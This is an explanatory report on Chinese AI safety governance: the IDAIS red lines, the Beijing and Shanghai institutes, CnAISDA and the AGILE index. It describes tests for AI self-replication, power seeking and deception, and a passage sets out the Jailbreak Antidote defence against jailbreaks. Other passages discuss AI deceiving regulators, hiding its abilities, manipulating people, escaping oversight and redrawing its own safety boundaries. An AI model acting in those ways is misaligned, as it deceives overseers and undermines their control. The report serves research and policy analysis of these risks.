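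On the first day the scientists compared research plans and possible regulations, then agreed on the text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name the officials, and enthusiasm at a private meeting is weak evidence that a ministry agrees.

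### What the red lines forbid, and how to test them

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with how scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to help prevent nuclear catastrophe. The five red lines follow. The signatories called for tests but did not design any, so the tests in the table are only illustrations.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | A possible test | Unclear wording |
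|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create equally able systems, without explicit human approval and assistance | Give a model its own files and a server on a sealed network, and see if it starts a working copy | What counts as "improve" |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Leave passwords or money within reach that the task does not require | "Unduly" |
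| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, on harmless substitute tasks | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Let a model attack a replica of a company's network | "Serious" and "equivalent harm" |
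| Deception | Consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | Train a model to hide a known ability, and see if inspectors find it | "Consistently" |

Self-copying is the easiest to test, because a working copy either exists or does not. Improvement is harder to test because it is gradual, and programmers routinely use AI to write code for the next AI. Because both approval and assistance are required, even a laboratory that approved a fully automated training run would cross the line if nobody assisted with it.

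The provision on power seeking is the vaguest. A trading program that earns money for its owner gains resources, and an assistant that manages a minister's diary gains influence, yet most people would accept both. The provision covers only systems that gain power "unduly", a term the signatories did not define.

For weapons, the result depends on whom the testers recruit, because a model might help a novice a great deal and a trained biologist hardly at all. The signatories did not specify which "actors" they meant. The reference to the weapons conventions is also imprecise, since those treaties bind states, not machines.

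The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, whereas the one on power seeking forbids an action. Developers can test for an ability before they release a model, but a ban on it also covers models that never misuse it. For example, a model that can find and repair holes in a bank's software can probably also break in, so it would cross the line. A ban on actions would allow such a model, but testers can't try every situation in which it might misbehave. In 2021, Huang and his co-authors had proposed assessing ability, motivation and behaviour separately, and the red lines would be clearer if the signatories had kept to that distinction.

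Deception matters most, because a model that can hide its abilities can pass all the other tests without regulators noticing. Better tests of the same kind would not solve this. Regulators need evidence that the model cannot easily fake, such as measurements of what happens inside it.

Some of these tests now exist. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with a report that examined 18 leading models for signs that they were near or across the framework's red lines. The framework's risk areas, as listed by Concordia AI, cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI. Power seeking is not a separate area, which is understandable because the Beijing text gives so little detail to test against.

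To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Countries would adopt common requirements, and access to global markets would depend on passing an international audit. The audit is the strongest measure in the text and the hardest to achieve, because China and the United States would have to let outsiders inspect a technology that both regard as strategic. The signatories did not name an auditor. They also dropped the Ditchley demand for immediate shutdown and asked only for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

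Developers would have to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. A mathematical proof requires an exact statement of what is forbidden, so it might work for a ban on copying but not for a ban on "undue" influence.

The signatories repeated a request made at Ditchley that companies and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang signed both texts, but later that March he publicly asked for at least 10 or 15%. For comparison, he said that makers of nuclear power plant equipment spend 95% of their research budgets on safety. Xue Lan, addressing a different part of the proposal, suggested worldwide rules for minimum safety, as in civil aviation, and national rules for ordinary uses of AI.

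### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt mainly with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), again signed by Zeng, Xue, Fu and Yao among others, proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories accepted that testing alone gives only a rough understanding of a model, and also called for monitoring after release.

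The Venice text also proposed an international body in which national safety authorities would meet and prepare plans for emergencies. It called for new funds for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI. Possible methods include audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. Futurism found the text relatively vague about what the risks are and how they would come about. That is true of the Venice text on its own, but it refers readers to the Beijing red lines.

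At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists declared that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They asked for safety checks before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body could verify. According to IDAIS's summary, the new red lines concern "actions" that AI must never take. Prohibiting actions avoids banning useful abilities, but makes it harder to establish before release that a system will comply.

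Beijing played a smaller part this time. The local partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, but the published list does not include Zeng or any of the BAAI leaders who had signed in 2024. Access to officials had improved. Around the time of the meeting, Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the series' fifth statement, about cyberattacks and biological misuse.

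### Other channels

Many of the same people worked together outside IDAIS. Yao and Xue co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024 with Bengio as lead author. The article warned of large-scale misuse and an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, which Britain commissioned after Bletchley to establish what scientists agree on about advanced AI. Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, according to Singer and colleagues.

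Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory body on AI at the Security Council debate where Zeng spoke. Zeng became a member, as did Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who led a group of scholars drafting a national AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the UN has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and that China supports both.

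Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, continued its talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution. These are "track II" talks, in which scholars and former officials discuss what governments may be unable to discuss themselves. Participants also produced a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes cooperation on AI safety may be thinking of AI systems escaping human control, while a Chinese listener may think of hackers or banned political content.

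Concordia AI connects many of these efforts. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out its first report on AI safety in China at Bletchley, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report. By its own account, Concordia AI chaired a session on advanced AI at Tsinghua's annual governance forum in December 2023, with speakers from Anthropic and xAI. It also translates work by Chinese experts and publishes a newsletter that foreigners often rely on for this subject. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since Tse signed the Shanghai statement and the organisation exists partly to encourage cooperation, but its newsletter usually makes clear when promises are non-binding.

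### Influence inside China

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers quote Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the dialogues, as saying that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements in forming policies and regulations, though he gave no example.

Singer and colleagues make a more careful case, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They argue that a small group of well-connected experts picked up ideas abroad and adapted them to Chinese politics. One of their examples is a safety panel at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024 that included the physicist Max Tegmark. Several Chinese panellists responded to his comments by speaking enthusiastically about a Chinese AI safety institute. Until then there had been no clear sign that China might create one. Elmgren and Guest record in *Chinese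 AISI Counterparts* (2024) that the conference had had a separate AI safety forum since 2023, with foreign speakers such as Russell.

The panel is good evidence that the idea came from abroad, since the first such institutes were British and American and an American prompted the discussion. The panellists had no power to found an institute, so the discussion is weak evidence of official intentions. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision but did not specify which risks it should cover. That decision would have been in preparation well before June.

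The wording of later documents is stronger evidence. In February 2025 CnAISDA, the new national network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, circulated a text in which it called for "early warning thresholds", as the Venice signatories had. In the Chinese version it also called for the means to curb the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models, almost the same phrase as in the Beijing red lines. Yao and Xue had signed both statements and helped to build the network, so they probably brought the ideas with them. Two months after its chief executive signed in Beijing, Zhipu was also the only Chinese developer to join a set of voluntary safety commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul.

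The national committee had already written in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing. The Ditchley statement had used the term earlier, but "red line" is also a common expression in Chinese politics, so Li may not have taken it from the statement.

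The signatories also spoke only for themselves, and official rules did not always retain the ideas. A committee of China's national standards body listed deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks in an early draft of a technical standard for generative AI. By May 2024 the committee was turning that document into a more authoritative national standard, and according to Elmgren and Guest, the first draft of the national standard did not mention long-term risks.

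## A city institute and a national network, from September 2024

On 3 September 2024 several bureaus of Beijing's city government set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), with Zeng as its head. China then had no national counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, and the abbreviation suggested an ambition to fill that role. The role went instead to CnAISDA, a network of older institutions that appeared in Paris five months later.

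### Beijing's institute and its rival in Shanghai

The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, according to the Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University that works with it. The institute is meant to connect safety research with self-regulation by companies and oversight by government, and to study long-term risks. Its academic partners include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua, and its company partners include the AI security firm RealAI. Beijing-AISI says it is building a system for evaluating the ethics and safety of AI. None of these aims gives it the power to inspect a company's model or stop its release.

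The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Zeng's deputy is Wei Kai. Wei directs the AI research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the national industry ministry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT already ran a platform that tests AI models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Wei therefore brought a link to the ministry and experience of testing, whereas Zeng's earlier centres had mostly written principles.

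The city's AI action plan of July 2024 dealt mainly with uses in fields such as robotics, education and health care. Its one paragraph on safety called for testing standards, checks on ethical alignment and a system of risk warnings.

Shanghai's local government had already set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July 2024, as a partnership between the governance centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest describe Beijing and Shanghai as "not-so-subtly vying" for promotion to the national level. Beijing-AISI hosted Britain's AI safety institute for a meeting in October 2024, which gave it some standing abroad.

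Shanghai had the stronger technical record. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published the same month, recommended five Chinese organisations as partners for foreign safety institutes. One was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chosen partly for its widely used evaluation platform and a test of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI and I-AIIG were also recommended, mainly for their international work. Neither of the new city bodies was on the list.

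### A defence inside the model

Beijing-AISI's name appeared on a technical paper within a month of its founding, so the work must have begun earlier, presumably in Zeng's laboratory at CASIA. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), with Zeng as corresponding author, proposes a defence against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a language model into answering harmful requests it would normally refuse. Other defences reword the prompt or retrain the model, which can be slow or require a lot of computing power and can make the model refuse harmless questions.

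Their method changes what happens inside the model while it is working. A language model passes a prompt through many layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long row of numbers that represents what the model has read so far. The researchers gave models harmless and openly harmful prompts and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which a set of points varies most. In the deeper layers, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate groups, and jailbreaks lay between them. Pushing the state along this direction, towards the harmful group, makes the model more likely to recognise a disguised request and refuse it:

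h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

Here h is the original state, d is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. The mask m is a row of ones and zeros that keeps only the largest 5% or so of d's components, and ⊙ means multiplying the two rows number by number. Since d and m can be calculated in advance, the adjustment takes almost no extra time.

The researchers tested nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. They measured usefulness by comparing the defended model's answers to ordinary questions with the undefended model's, and a score of 50 means the answers were equally good. The table compares their method with SemanticSmoothLLM, one of six rival defences.

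| Model | Harmful requests blocked, no defence | Blocked with Jailbreak Antidote | Usefulness | Blocked with SemanticSmoothLLM | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5 | 83.9% | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0 | 88.1% | 31.8 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8 | 72.3% | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9 | 86.6% | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4 | 79.4% | 33.9 |

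The method's main advantage is that it makes the model only slightly less useful. On the last two models, the rival blocked more requests but answered ordinary questions much worse. The balance between protection and usefulness depends on the settings. A larger α blocks more requests but makes the model overcautious. Adjusting every component instead of 5% makes the model much less useful, while adjusting only 0.5% gives little protection.

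The published results probably contain an error, because two different models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, have practically identical figures in every column. The results for the other seven models do not depend on those rows. More fundamentally, the method strengthens a tendency to refuse that the developer has already trained into the model, so it cannot help with dangers the model does not recognise. It also works only where the operator controls the model's internals. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the adjustment out or, as Shen and his co-authors admit, reverse it.

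### Aligning people as well as machines

In 2025 Beijing unveiled another body led by Zeng, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI in accord with human values and intentions even when it is more capable than people. CASIA leads the laboratory together with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Liu Chao, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, is the laboratory's deputy director. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* describes the laboratory's goal as a "Beijing Solution" for controllable superintelligence that combines outside supervision with mechanisms inside the AI.

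*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (April 2025), sets out the theory behind this programme. It starts from a weakness in the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the model understands much more than its raters, they can no longer tell good answers from bad. OpenAI researchers had tested an alternative, using a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and his colleagues object that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor, and that a superintelligence might have no reason to remain a "learner".

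They propose two kinds of alignment that support each other. The outer kind uses automated tests to find and explain where a system departs from human values, and then corrects it. It also sets fixed red lines and leaves final decisions to people. The inner kind is Zeng's existing programme of giving machines a sense of self and then empathy, which should lead to moral intuition and finally moral reasoning. They model this sequence on the evolution of morality in mammals, which began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and larger groups. They argue that developers should start now, while AI is still controllable, and teach it as they would a child.

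Zeng and his co-authors acknowledge that a machine skilled at reading minds could use the skill to manipulate people and escape oversight, a risk that CLAI's 2023 principles did not acknowledge. But the analogy with mammals is incomplete, because natural selection favoured parents who cared for their young, and machines face no comparable pressure unless their designers create it. Mammals also tend to favour their own kin and group, a bias that would be dangerous in a superintelligence that did not see people as part of its group.

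The most controversial part is "co-alignment" itself. Zeng and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values, and would ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They conclude that people should adapt their own values, as Zeng had already argued, and work out shared ones with the machines. There is a case for this, since human morality has changed before and a system fixed to the values of 2025 might preserve their mistakes. However, the proposal removes the standard for judging whether alignment has succeeded. If a superintelligence persuaded people to accept what it wanted, an observer could not easily distinguish this from successful co-alignment. The red lines and the human right to decide offer some protection, but only if they are exempt from renegotiation, and the paper also proposes that AI be able to redraw its own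 "safety boundaries".

The proposal includes no experiment but cites two studies by members of the same group as early evidence. Both studies involve simple agents that put others' interests before their own. Zeng and his co-authors concede that even a well-designed process gives "no guarantee" of harmony.

### Ranking countries

Zeng's organisations also compare countries' AI governance. CLAI and the CASIA ethics centre published the first edition of their index, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), in February 2024. It scored 14 countries on 39 indicators in four groups: a country's level of AI development, the conditions for governing AI, its laws and other instruments, and their effectiveness. The United States came first with 72.3 points and China second with 68.5.

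In July 2025, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 40 countries on 43 indicators and moved China into first place. Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory had joined as publishers. The report attributed the American fall to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, especially the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe AI, while China's policies had been "more consistent and stable".

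The repeal did happen, but the ranking depends on debatable choices. The index's guiding principle is that governance should match development, yet it awards points for development itself, including research papers, supercomputers and start-ups, rather than measuring the gap between the two. A country with a large AI industry therefore scores well before its governance is considered. Several of the 2024 indicators gave credit for merely having something, such as a set of government AI principles, whether or not anyone enforced it. Reported AI incidents lowered a country's score, although a free press reports more of them. The measure of effectiveness included public optimism about AI, which can be high even where the technology is poorly controlled.

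The authors also have an interest in the outcome. Zeng sits on the national committee that wrote some of China's AI norms, and the national government and the city of Beijing paid for the 2025 edition. This does not prove bias, and the 2024 edition had put the United States ahead. Still, the ranking seems to depend a lot on the method. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai also assessed 40 countries for another Chinese index and placed China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US*. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) treats the gaps that the AGILE Index reveals as more useful than its ranking of countries. In 2025, for example, richer countries averaged 58 points for governance instruments, while middle-income countries averaged 38.

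### A national network with a Tsinghua address

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight initial members: BAAI, CASIA, CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a second think tank under the industry ministry. The list does not include Beijing-AISI or its Shanghai rival.

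The government included older institutions from both cities, which avoided choosing a winner. Beijing-AISI's leaders are also connected to the network. Zeng's employer, CASIA, and Wei's, CAICT, are members, and Singer and colleagues count Zeng among four notable figures who helped to build it. The other three, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, work at Tsinghua, which also provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number.

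Zeng had tried to form his own network, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, and presented the network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Either he already knew of the official plan or its organisers took over a name he was using. In both cases he was close to the project, but it was centred at Tsinghua, not at any of the bodies he directed.

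In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year, had more than 100 full-time employees and tested advanced models, which CnAISDA left to its members. CnAISDA's website was only in English. In its English name, safety comes before development, but in Chinese the order is reversed.

### Influence at home or a seat abroad

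These features support the view of Singer and his co-authors that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. The timing also fits. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, whose ten founding members did not include China. Some Chinese scientists attended, but only as individuals. CnAISDA appeared less than three months later and offered to represent China at such meetings.

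Party documents provide the evidence for influence at home. In July 2024 a plenum, a full meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, called for AI safety supervision and listed it among matters of public safety such as epidemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, not the dangers the scientists had stressed. A provincial official went further in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, and asked for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

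The Politburo's study session of April 2025 is stronger evidence. It was only the second on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The scientists who met in Venice had asked for early warnings and emergency plans seven months earlier. A wish to join international talks does not explain why the leaders would discuss such measures among themselves. But Chinese officials use similar language for floods and epidemics, and Singer and his co-authors suggest only that the experts behind CnAISDA may have had some influence.

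Technical guidance changed more clearly. In September 2024 a committee of the national standards body published a safety framework that listed biological weapons and loss of human control among AI's risks but offered few measures against them. A second version followed a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as closer to an instruction manual, with measures such as kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. Neither version is binding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that CAICT manages. CAICT's position within the industry ministry probably mattered more to companies than anything Beijing-AISI published.

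Geopolitechs finds that the academics' debates have had little effect on policy and that the internet regulator has become cautious about new binding rules. It also finds that a planned world AI organisation, promoted by China, is set to replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel abroad.

American policy also made the seat less useful. The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that already included Megvii. American suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled technology to a listed organisation. Talking to BAAI's scientists remains legal, but the listing makes a joint technical test harder to arrange and easier to attack politically. BAAI had other partners, including Singapore, which had worked with it on probing AI systems for weaknesses. It also kept the city's support. Beijing's mayor spoke at the opening of its annual conference in June 2025,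 according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

### From Beijing to the US Capitol

In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, his partner since the workshops on cross-cultural cooperation, launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). The network belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. The network's members include Wei Kai, Liu Chao and Yang Yaodong, along with researchers from Germany, Brazil, Russia and elsewhere, and Xue is on its advisory board. Its founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), asks researchers to warn of risks, advise governments and listen to the public. The statement is much vaguer than the red lines Zeng signed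 in 2024, and contains no thresholds, tests or demands on companies.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced a testing centre in March 2026, which gives the city another AI safety body besides Beijing-AISI.

On 30 April 2026 Zeng and Xue spoke at a public meeting on existential risks from AI in the US Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them along with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. In his answers, published in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called international efforts fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and rivalry between states. He rejected the idea of an AI race between China and the United States and proposed that they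 cooperate on safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures.

Asked what China was doing, Xue said that its regulators act quickly, accept that their first rules will have gaps and correct them later. They prefer persuasion to heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. This approach suits problems that become visible while there is still time to fix them. It is less suitable for loss of control, the subject of the meeting, because the first serious failure might be irreversible. Xue also said that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems".
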